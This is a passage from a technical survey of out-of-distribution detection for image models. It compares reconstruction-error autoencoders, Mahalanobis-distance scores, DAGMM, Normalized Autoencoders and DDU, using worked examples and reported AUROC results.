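Suppose each data point is a pair (x, y), where x and y are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps x and drops y, so its encoder is f(x, y) = x and its decoder is g(z) = (z, 0).

| Input | Reconstruction | Error | Code | Density of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), an ordinary point | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 |
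| (100, 0) | (100, 0) | 0 | 100 | about 10⁻²¹⁷² |
| (0, 5) | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0.40 |

A detector needs both the reconstruction error and the density of the code to catch both outliers, because (100, 0) has a lower reconstruction error than almost every training point and (0, 5) has the most common code.

In this example there is a correct way to add them up. The two directions are independent, so the negative log density in the plane is, apart from a constant,

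z²/2 + e²/(2 × 0.1²)

where z is the code and e the error. This is 1 on average for the training data, 5,000 for (100, 0) and 1,250 for (0, 5). The weight of the error depends on how thin the data are. If they had a standard deviation of 1 across the line as well, (0, 5) would score only 12.5. Böhm and Seljak's score for images has the same two parts.

### Adding a distance between codes

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, suspected that outliers like (100, 0) cause many of the failures on images. They noticed that their autoencoders sometimes reconstructed unfamiliar digits with less error than many familiar ones, which no threshold on the error can correct. Their remedy adds the Mahalanobis distance of the code z = f(x), a measure that others had already applied to the features of classifiers:

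D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so it is 100 for the point (100, 0). The combined score is α·D(z) + β·(reconstruction error). The weights α and β scale each part to have a standard deviation of 1 on held-out familiar images, so choosing them requires no OOD examples.

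They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit, treated the other nine digits as OOD, and tried ten code lengths from 2 to 798. In their main comparison, the combined score had the higher AUROC on eight of the ten digits. For the digit 3, for example, AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912. It fell slightly for 1 and sharply for 5, from 0.920 to 0.802.

The result for 5 probably says more about the choice of code length than about the score. The main comparison uses code lengths at which the error alone does well, and for 5 that length is 2. The full results for 2 and 5 show a different pattern:

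| Familiar digit, score | Code length 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, error only | 0.872 | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.715 | 0.691 |
| 2, combined | 0.820 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.662 |
| 5, error only | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.732 | 0.751 |
| 5, combined | 0.802 | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.885 | 0.755 |

As codes get longer, the reconstruction error becomes less useful and the distance between codes becomes more useful. Böhm and Seljak later found the same shift with FashionMNIST. With codes of 512 numbers, the distance no longer helps much either, possibly because the covariance matrix has over 130,000 separate entries to estimate from about 5,000 images. Picking the best length for either score requires OOD examples, so the combined score's main practical advantage is that it works over a wider range of lengths.

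A single mean and covariance suit a training set that contains only one digit, but they can fail when the training codes form several clusters. If the codes form two equal clusters, centred on −3 and 3, their mean is 0, and an input with the code 0 gets a distance of zero although no training code is near it. Denouden and colleagues left training sets with several classes to future work.

### Fitting a mixture and an autoencoder together

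A mixture of Gaussians can model data with separate clusters. In *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Zong, Song and colleagues (2018) present DAGMM, which fits such a mixture to the codes and reconstruction errors together. They object to training the autoencoder first and fitting the density afterwards, because a code optimised only for reconstruction may omit information the density model needs.

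DAGMM works in four steps:

1. The autoencoder encodes and reconstructs the input. The model appends measures of the reconstruction error, such as the error relative to the size of the input, to the code.
2. A second network receives this longer vector and estimates the probability that it belongs to each of the Gaussians.
3. These probabilities determine each Gaussian's weight, mean and covariance, as weighted averages over the training inputs.
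4. The input's score is its negative log density under the mixture, which the paper calls its energy.

The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, a multiple of the average energy, and a penalty on small variances. In the line example, the vector would contain both the code and the error, so a fitted Gaussian would give high energy to both (100, 0) and (0, 5).

The penalty is necessary because the encoder can lower the energy by shrinking the codes while the decoder compensates. A coordinate with variance v contributes ½[1 + log(2πv)] to the average energy, which falls without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 0 the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the density formula can't be evaluated. DAGMM adds the sum of 1/v over all coordinates and Gaussians, multiplied by a small constant c. With c = 0.05 relative to the energy, the total for one coordinate is smallest at v = 2c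 = 0.1, and shrinking v further increases the loss.

The penalty depends only on the variances, not the correlations. Two almost perfectly correlated coordinates, each with variance 1, have a nearly singular covariance matrix but a penalty of only 2c, so the penalty makes singular covariances less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Combining the two scores in one model did not make DAGMM reliable on images. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained detectors on nine of the MNIST digits and treated the tenth as OOD, repeating the test with each digit held out. DAGMM's average AUROC was 0.423, worse than guessing, while an ordinary autoencoder with the same layers reached 0.677 using reconstruction error alone. They do not explain DAGMM's result. Joint training may have let the encoder erase the differences between familiar and unfamiliar digits, which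 is also a risk in the density-matrix method of Gallego-Mejia and colleagues.

### Networks that reconstruct unfamiliar images

An average of 0.677 is also poor for such a simple task. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.537 when 9 was the missing digit and 0.131 when 1 was missing. The score of 0.131 means that it usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the digits it had trained on. Yoon and colleagues call this outlier reconstruction.

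An autoencoder trained on MNIST failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input. But it did rebuild a blank image, letters from other alphabets and pieces of digits, probably because it reconstructs each part of an image separately. A 9, for example, resembles a 4 laid over a 7, so the other digits supply all the strokes needed to rebuild it. To test this explanation, Yoon and colleagues erased the upper or lower half of MNIST digits. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.523 for these half digits, which a person would spot immediately, and 0.761 for images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another.

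Reconstruction error fails on colour photographs in much the same way as density. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.175 for SVHN and 0.006 for uniform grey images. A linear autoencoder shows why low-contrast images get low errors. Halving an image's contrast around the average training image also halves the difference between the image and its reconstruction, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. A faded copy of a training image therefore always scores as more normal than the original.

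One remedy is to limit what the decoder can draw on. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) add a memory of patterns from the training data to the autoencoder, so that it has more difficulty reconstructing other inputs. Yoon and colleagues point out that this also makes the network generalise less well to new inputs that resemble the training data, so the errors on those inputs rise too.

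### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders in general can reconstruct outliers perfectly, as happened with (100, 0) in the line example. Their proof begins with principal component analysis, which keeps only the d directions in which the data vary most. It reconstructs every point in the plane of those directions exactly, so a point in that plane can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have zero error. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the same plane, so it also reconstructs these outliers with zero error.

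Most autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Each unit is therefore linear except where it switches on or off. Far enough from the data in a given direction, no more units switch, and the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes prove that perfect reconstruction can continue far from the data, but their proof covers only a simple dataset on a diagonal line. For other data they rely on experiments. In one, they trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and found an area well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the region the data occupied.

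Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not reconstruct points far from the data. When the data formed two clusters, however, reconstruction error was low in a band between them. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Its code had only two numbers, so the network could not have learned to copy every input. They searched the space of codes and found that the point (−4.2, −5.2), which lies away from the training codes, decoded to a shape that resembled no digit. The autoencoder reconstructed this shape with a squared error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. For a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images.

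These gaps somewhat overstate the problem. Unlike the decoder's own output, a real image always has some detail that the decoder cannot produce, so decoded images have an advantage in reconstruction error even when they look ordinary. Bouman and Heskes also searched for the failures deliberately, and report that they did not occur in every case. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. One suspicious-looking region contained slanted 1s, which the network was right to accept.

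Even so, the instability is a serious drawback for a detector, because familiar data alone does not reveal whether a particular network has such regions. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on the detector, using gradient descent when the code is too long for a grid search.

A score computed on the codes would probably detect the shape at (−4.2, −5.2), as it detects (100, 0). It is less certain to detect the blend of 0 and 1, because the blend's code lies where the two classes meet. Bouman and Heskes conclude from such cases that distances and densities in latent space don't always solve the problem.

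### The Normalized Autoencoder

Yoon and colleagues change the training so that the autoencoder learns not to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs. They treat the reconstruction error ℓ(x) as an energy and turn it into a density:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

The temperature T sets how fast the density falls as the error rises. The normalising constant Ω is the integral of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest density is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest error.

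The ordinary autoencoder in the line example cannot be turned into a density in this way. Its squared error is y², which is zero along the whole line, so exp(−y²/T) has an infinite integral. To get a finite one, the error has to rise along the line too. Suppose that the network may shrink the horizontal coordinate when it reconstructs a point. Maximum likelihood then leads to T = 0.02 and the reconstruction (0.9x, 0), with a squared error of 0.01x² + y². Dividing by T gives

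x²/2 + 50y²

which is exactly the sum of the two scores in the line example. The point (100, 0) now comes back as (90, 0), with a squared error of 100, and (0, 5) has a squared error of 25. Training points average 0.02. A single reconstruction error now catches both outliers, at the price of slightly worse reconstructions of the training data.

For images, nobody can compute Ω, but training needs only its gradient. The gradient of the average negative log likelihood with respect to the network's weights is

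(1/T) · ( E_data[∇ℓ(x)] − E_model[∇ℓ(x′)] )

The x are training images, and the x′ are negative samples drawn from the model's current density. Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on the training images and raises it on the negative samples. If the network reconstructs an unfamiliar image well, that image has a high density under the model, so it should eventually be drawn as a negative sample. Training then raises its reconstruction error. Training settles when the negative samples are distributed like the training data.

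This depends on finding the images that need suppressing. The usual sampler repeatedly takes small steps towards lower error, adding random noise to each. If it starts from training images and takes only a few steps, it never reaches distant outliers. Yoon and colleagues instead first search briefly for codes whose decoded images have low error, then decode the result and take further steps in pixel space. This works because images with low error tend to lie close to images the decoder can produce.

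Almost all of the benefit comes from where the sampler starts. On the MNIST test with one digit held out, starting from decoded images gave an average AUROC of 0.955. Two standard ways of starting gave 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than the ordinary autoencoder's 0.677.

The table compares the Normalized Autoencoder with other detectors. Glow and PixelCNN++ use low density as the score, and the others use reconstruction error. The denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise from its input.

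| Detector | MNIST, 1 held out | MNIST, 9 held out | CIFAR-10, single grey | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | ImageNet, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.655 | 0.102 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.124 | 0.625 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.669 | 0.102 |
| VAE | 0.391 | 0.721 | 0.002 | 0.191 | 0.662 | 0.132 |
| Glow | 0.014 | 0.426 | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.419 | 0.169 |
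| PixelCNN++ | 0.030 | 0.497 | 0.000 | 0.074 | 0.639 | 0.027 |
| Normalized Autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.985 |

The Normalized Autoencoder detects outliers far better than the other methods on every pair, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the two-step method had failed. Yoon and colleagues argue that simple images are easy for a decoder to produce, so the sampler finds them and training suppresses them. They take the result as evidence that the models' architecture, rather than likelihood itself, caused the earlier failures. The model detects outliers well even though it generates mediocre images. Its portraits had an FID of 94, compared with 48 for a VAE.

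One weakness of the comparison is that Yoon and colleagues chose settings such as the code length using a separate set of OOD images (plain grey images for MNIST and handwritten digits for the colour photographs). This seems to have put the ordinary autoencoder at a disadvantage. In a separate test with the digit 9 held out, its AUROC was 0.825 with eight-number codes, much better than the 0.537 in the table. The Normalized Autoencoder still scored higher at its own best code length, reaching 0.926, but it scored only 0.550 with four-number codes.

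It is also sensitive to other settings. In shortened runs with 9 held out, the standard set-up reached 0.957. The result dropped to 0.839 without the search among codes and to 0.662 without restricting the codes to the surface of a sphere. A run without ordinary autoencoder training beforehand ended at 0.552.

Once trained, the network scores images as fast as an ordinary autoencoder, because each image takes a single pass through the network, but training is much slower. On CIFAR-10, each negative sample takes 20 steps in code space and 40 in pixel space, and a single step can require as much computation as a training step of an ordinary autoencoder. On one graphics processor, one pass through the training data took about 10 minutes for MNIST and 500 seconds for CIFAR-10. At 50 passes, that is roughly eight hours for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10, in addition to the ordinary training beforehand.

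### What denoising reveals about density

Negative samples are not the only way to connect reconstruction with density. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with added Gaussian noise and learns to return the clean original. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that, for small noise, the best reconstruction r(x) is

r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

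where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the density of the data. The reconstruction minus the input therefore points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest.

Many clean inputs could have produced a given noisy one, and the best guess under squared error is their average. If the data are denser to the right, more of these candidates lie to the right, so the average shifts that way. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the best reconstruction is x/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1, an input of 3 is reconstructed as 2.9703. Dividing the shift of −0.0297 by σ² gives −2.97, close to the true slope of the log density at 3, which is −3.

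*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) credits Vincent (2011) with the first formal link between regularised autoencoders and the distribution of their inputs. Vincent's result required a reconstruction function of a particular form, whereas Alain and Bengio's requires only a sufficiently flexible network, unlimited data and perfect training. They also prove the same formula for an autoencoder trained without noise but with a penalty of σ² times the squared steepness of the reconstruction function r. The penalty pulls the reconstruction towards a constant, and it outweighs the reconstruction error in directions where the data hardly vary.

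The size of the reconstruction error is then σ² times the steepness of the log density, and steepness does not determine density. The log density is flat both at a peak and at the bottom of a valley, so the error is zero at both. Suppose that the data form two equal Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −3 and 3. The density has a local minimum at 0, midway between them, so the error there is zero. The error is also practically zero at 3, where the density is 45 times as high. A point at 4 is an ordinary member of a cluster but has an error of about σ², so the score ranks it as more unusual than a point at 0. Alain and Bengio observed this with data along a spiral, where the error was also low halfway between neighbouring arms.

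Adding up the slopes along a path from one input to another gives the difference in their log densities. This leaves the normalising constant unknown, but a detector doesn't need it to rank inputs. The bigger problem is that the path usually crosses regions without data, where a network trained with small noise has never received inputs. Alain and Bengio show a trained network whose arrows lead to false peaks away from the spiral. Training with more noise would cover more of the space, but the network would then learn a blurred density. The arrows of a real network also need not be the slopes of any function, and when they aren't, two paths between the same inputs can give different totals.

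Alain and Bengio conclude that reconstruction error is not an energy, but Yoon and colleagues' method treats it as one. Both can be right because they train their networks differently. In the two-cluster example, a perfect denoiser has zero error at 0, which lies in the gap between the clusters. If a Normalized Autoencoder had zero error there, it would assign that point the highest density. Its sampler would then produce points from the gap, and training would raise the error at those points.

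## Gaussian densities on the features of a trained classifier

A classifier only has to keep the information that separates its classes, whereas an autoencoder has to keep whatever it needs to rebuild its input. The classifier's last layers usually gather the training inputs of each class into a cluster, which is easy to model with a Gaussian. Anyone who already has a classifier can use its features without training another model.

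### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. Let f(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the mean of class c, and Σ a covariance matrix that all the classes share. An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

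M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The choice of Gaussians has a theoretical motive. If the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' theorem would give class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its last step. The log density of every class contains the term −½ f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x), which cancels from the class probabilities because it is the same for all classes. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which would reveal an unfamiliar input because it falls fastest as the features move away from the data.

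This does not prove that real features are Gaussian, since many other distributions lead to the same class probabilities. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features might be Gaussian. They also assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the accuracy of the network's own output. This suggests that the Gaussians fit well in the region between the classes, but it doesn't test the tails, where many OOD inputs would fall.

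The table shows their results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The last column gives the share of SVHN images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 55% |
| The same, with altered inputs | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
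| Several layers and altered inputs | 0.991 | 96% |

On this pair, the distance alone already detects OOD images far better than the densities of image models do. Most of the remaining gain comes from two additions. The first changes each test image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class mean, which reduces the distance more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones. The second takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers.

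Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both additions on 1,000 images from each dataset, including the OOD one, so the best results depend on having examples of house numbers in advance. They also tried replacing the OOD images with adversarial ones, which are in-distribution images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The AUROC then fell from 0.991 to 0.955 for the CIFAR-10 network. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the share of house numbers detected fell from 92% to 42%.

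### When a class has fewer examples than features

A shared covariance matrix can be estimated from the training images of every class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate matrix for each class, which can describe clusters of different shapes but must be estimated from far fewer images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If the encoder produces 768 features, the 500 deviations from the class mean span at most 499 dimensions, because they add up to zero.

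The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining 269 directions. The fitted Gaussian is therefore confined to a flat surface with no volume, and any input off that surface has zero density. This resembles the case of data that lie on a surface without volume, except that the surface here may exist only because the sample is small.

Familiar inputs usually fall outside the sheet too. Suppose the features of a class follow a standard Gaussian in all 768 dimensions. A new image of that class then lies at a squared distance of about 770 from the estimated mean, and about 270 of that comes from directions outside the sheet. Every new image, familiar or not, would therefore have zero density. Real features vary mostly in a few directions, so the part outside the sheet is usually smaller, but it is rarely zero.

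One way to avoid the division by zero is to use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance matrix only in the directions where it has some variance. *Igeood* (2022) uses it for the method of Lee and colleagues and notes that even the shared matrix often lacks full rank. The pseudo-inverse ignores differences in the other directions instead of penalizing them infinitely, so an input that differs from the class mean only in those directions gets a distance of zero.

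The usual alternative is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, replacing Σ_c with Σ_c + εI. If an input's deviation from the mean has components aᵢ in the directions with estimated variances vᵢ, and length r outside the sheet, its squared distance becomes

Σᵢ aᵢ² / (vᵢ + ε) + r² / ε

Now every density is positive, but ε determines how much a deviation outside the sheet counts. If one input deviates by 3 outside the sheet and another deviates by 10 inside it, in a direction with variance 1, their squared distances are 900 and 99 when ε = 0.01, so the first is far more unusual. When ε = 1, their squared distances are 9 and 50, so the second is more unusual. When ε is tiny, the score depends almost entirely on r, the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. When ε is very large, the score ranks inputs by ordinary distance from the mean. We cannot determine the true variance outside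 the sheet from the class's training images, because none of them deviate in those directions.

The constant also affects comparisons between classes. A class with 400 training images has 100 more flat directions than one with 500. With ε = 0.000001, each extra flat direction multiplies the density at the class mean by 1,000 relative to a direction with variance 1, so the class with less data gets a far higher peak density.

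An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that choosing ε to maximize the likelihood of held-out images can hurt detection. They fitted Gaussians with a shared covariance to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet images, then gradually moved the covariance from its estimated value to the identity matrix. The likelihood of in-distribution test images fell, while the AUROC for detecting images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 rose at every step.

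### Feature collapse

If the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a Gaussian density can't separate them, whatever its covariance. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* calls this feature collapse, a term it takes from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. For example, a classifier can tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour alone, in which case its encoder gives a red ball the same features as a ripe tomato.

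Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, point out that this follows from something classifiers do well, which is to ignore whatever the task does not require. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so it can lose information about the input but never recover any. In terms of entropy,

H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ …

where z₀, z₁ and so on are the outputs of successive layers. (This holds for whole-number pixel values. The entropy of a continuous variable can rise if a layer merely stretches it.)

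Postels and colleagues fitted densities at different depths of the network. Densities in early layers flagged more of the new data as OOD, while those in later layers behaved more like the disagreement among several separately trained networks, a standard but compute-intensive measure of uncertainty. They don't regard the later layers' lower detection rate as purely a drawback. A warning about a slightly altered image is of little use if the model still classifies it correctly, and the later layers flag fewer such images.

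They also trained classifiers with a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features. The loss was the classification loss plus λ times the squared reconstruction error, so the features had to keep information that classification did not require. OOD detection improved, but close to the training data the uncertainty predicted the classifier's errors less well.

### Encoders that preserve distances

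Another remedy is to require different inputs to have different features. Following earlier work, Mukhoti and colleagues want the encoder to satisfy

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

for all inputs x₁ and x₂. Here d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F a distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, for example, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes to an input from moving its features a long way.

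Two design choices push a network towards this. The first is residual connections, in which a block outputs its input plus a learned change, x + g(x), so the input is not simply replaced. The second is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ + g(x₁) − x₂ − g(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

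For c below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. But the bounds multiply from block to block. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the final distance can be anywhere between 0.001 and 58 times the original one, so near-collapse is still possible. In their experiments on digits, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to set the limit on each layer to 3. At that value, this argument no longer gives a positive lower bound, so any protection from collapse has to be shown by experiment.

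Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of each class's features, and weight each class's Gaussian by its share of the training data.
3. For a new input, add up the weighted densities. A low total marks it as unfamiliar. If the total is high, use the classifier's own probabilities to judge how ambiguous the input is.

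Two earlier methods combine similar constraints with a special output layer. DUQ scores an input by its distance to learned class centres and constrains the encoder with a gradient penalty. SNGP uses spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these output layers were necessary once the features were suitably constrained.

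### How well DDU detects unfamiliar images

The first test used digits from MNIST and an equal number of deliberately ambiguous ones, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9. The OOD images were clothing from FashionMNIST. The entropy of the class probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.84 for each of three networks, because it was high for ambiguous digits as well as for clothing. The feature density did worse than entropy with LeNet, a small early network (0.714), but better with VGG-16, a larger network without residual connections (0.890), and with a ResNet-18 that used spectral normalisation (0.999).

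The results for colour images are averages over 25 training runs of a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with many features per layer. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small ImageNet photographs. The table gives the AUROC, with the training set listed first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
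| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| Gaussians without spectral normalisation | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Entropy, average of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

These results are good, given that DDU needs no OOD examples for tuning and takes about a fifth as much compute to run as the five networks. They also resolve the question about output layers, since plain Gaussians did better than DUQ and SNGP on every pair.

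The evidence for the two-sided inequality is weaker. Spectral normalisation made a clear difference for CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, but added at most 0.02 elsewhere and nothing for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that residual connections matter more, since the density of VGG-16 features reached only 0.893 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But VGG-16 is also less accurate and differs from the Wide-ResNet in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections.

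DDU did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of images from other classes chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently label them. Its AUROC was 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider version. The entropy of class probabilities scored about 0.5 with both networks, partly because of how the images were selected.

### Why distances cannot survive everywhere

The lower bound cannot hold for all inputs if the encoder produces fewer features than there are pixel values. In the turntable example, where each photograph's code is a single number, a full turn of the cup must include two opposite views with the same code. This is because the difference between a view's code and the opposite view's code changes sign after half a turn, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

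The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions. Any continuous map from a sphere in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same values. Suppose an encoder turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. We can draw a sphere around any image in a 641-dimensional slice of pixel space. At least one pair of opposite images on that sphere must have identical features. The inequality would then require K_L times the distance between them to be at most zero, which is impossible for a positive K_L.

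The theorem does not specify the two images, and both may look like static, so an encoder could still preserve distances among the inputs that matter. Pope and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 images have about 26 intrinsic dimensions, and a 26-dimensional surface can fit into 640 dimensions without folding over itself. But an OOD detector also needs the encoder to separate inputs on that surface from inputs off it, and the training data contain no examples off the surface.

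I also doubt that a strict lower bound based on pixel distances would be desirable. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than replacing a small object in it. A good classifier should give the shifted photograph nearly the same features, which the inequality forbids if K_L is large. A K_L small enough to allow this also lets the encoder ignore the replaced object.

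### Tests on gradual shifts

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tests DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR, the method of Postels and colleagues with the added decoder. It measures how well each method's uncertainty tracks the model's errors as the inputs change, rather than how well it separates two datasets. In one experiment, networks trained on MNIST were given digits rotated in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180. If the regularisation works as intended, strengthening it should make uncertainty track errors more closely. Only MIR clearly showed this effect.

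In a second experiment, the network had to label every pixel of street scenes. Ensembles of networks, and a less computationally demanding approximation that randomly switches off parts of one network, gave better uncertainty estimates than most of the single-network methods. Only SNGP consistently beat the entropy of the class probabilities. The methods that fit a density to hidden features, DDU and MIR, did particularly badly on the more realistic shifts, which came from a driving simulator.

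These results are a serious warning about using feature density as a general measure of reliability. They are less conclusive about the density itself, because *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* had to make a further assumption to apply DDU and MIR to whole scenes, namely that the features at different positions are independent and identically distributed. In a street scene, however, the sky is nearly always above the road.

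### Overlap created by lost information

Feature collapse is one case of a problem that Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath described in 2019 for domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one population work on another. A common approach is to look for a representation in which the two populations overlap. They warned that a representation can create this overlap by discarding information needed for prediction.

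Suppose a model predicts from photographs of wall switches whether the lamp is on. All the training photographs come from the United States, where up usually means on. The encoder keeps the position of the switch and drops the design of the plate. In Britain, down usually means on. If half the switches in both countries are up, British and American photographs have the same distribution of features. The training data therefore cover the features of every British photograph, but nearly every prediction for those photographs is wrong.

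Canadian plates may also differ from American ones, but up means on in Canada, so the same model would be right there. Without labels, we could see from the full photographs that the plates looked different, but not whether the difference mattered. Density in the feature space cannot provide this information, and neither can a classifier that is accurate on the training data, since the plate is irrelevant in that data.

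### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues argue that feature-based detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from another distribution. To show this, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the task did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they used dogs as the OOD images, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

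Three classes are very few, so they also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD (classes outside the usual 1,000), Textures (patterns such as stripes) and iNaturalist (nature photographs). They split the detector's error into parts using two oracles, which are detectors given information that no real detector would have.

The first oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images. On the harder sets, it too failed to separate them fully. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a linear classifier. If the OOD features surrounded the in-distribution features, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance could separate the two perfectly. The oracle is still a useful indication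 of how much information the features contain.

The second oracle also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but only along selected directions. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the combined in-distribution and OOD features, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

A simple calculation shows how irrelevant directions can do so much damage. Suppose that in-distribution features are standard Gaussian and OOD features differ only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one direction. The squared distance adds up all directions equally, so random variation in the others hides the shift:

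| Directions used | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|
| only the relevant one | 0.97 |
| 32, including the relevant one | 0.76 |
| 768, including the relevant one | 0.56 |

Discarding the irrelevant directions requires knowing which one is relevant, and that depends on the OOD data. For one of the ImageNet networks, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. Two methods designed to down-weight irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data gave little or no improvement on the two vision transformers, which were the more accurate networks tested.

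This creates a difficulty for distance-preserving encoders, which Li and colleagues did not test. Such an encoder might keep the difference between cats and dogs, but it would also keep many other differences, and each one adds noise to the distance. Preventing feature collapse can therefore worsen the problem of irrelevant features.

### The case against generative detectors

Li and colleagues also reject replacing classifiers with generative models of the inputs. They argue that the probability of an input being OOD depends on the ratio of two densities, and a generative model provides only one of them.

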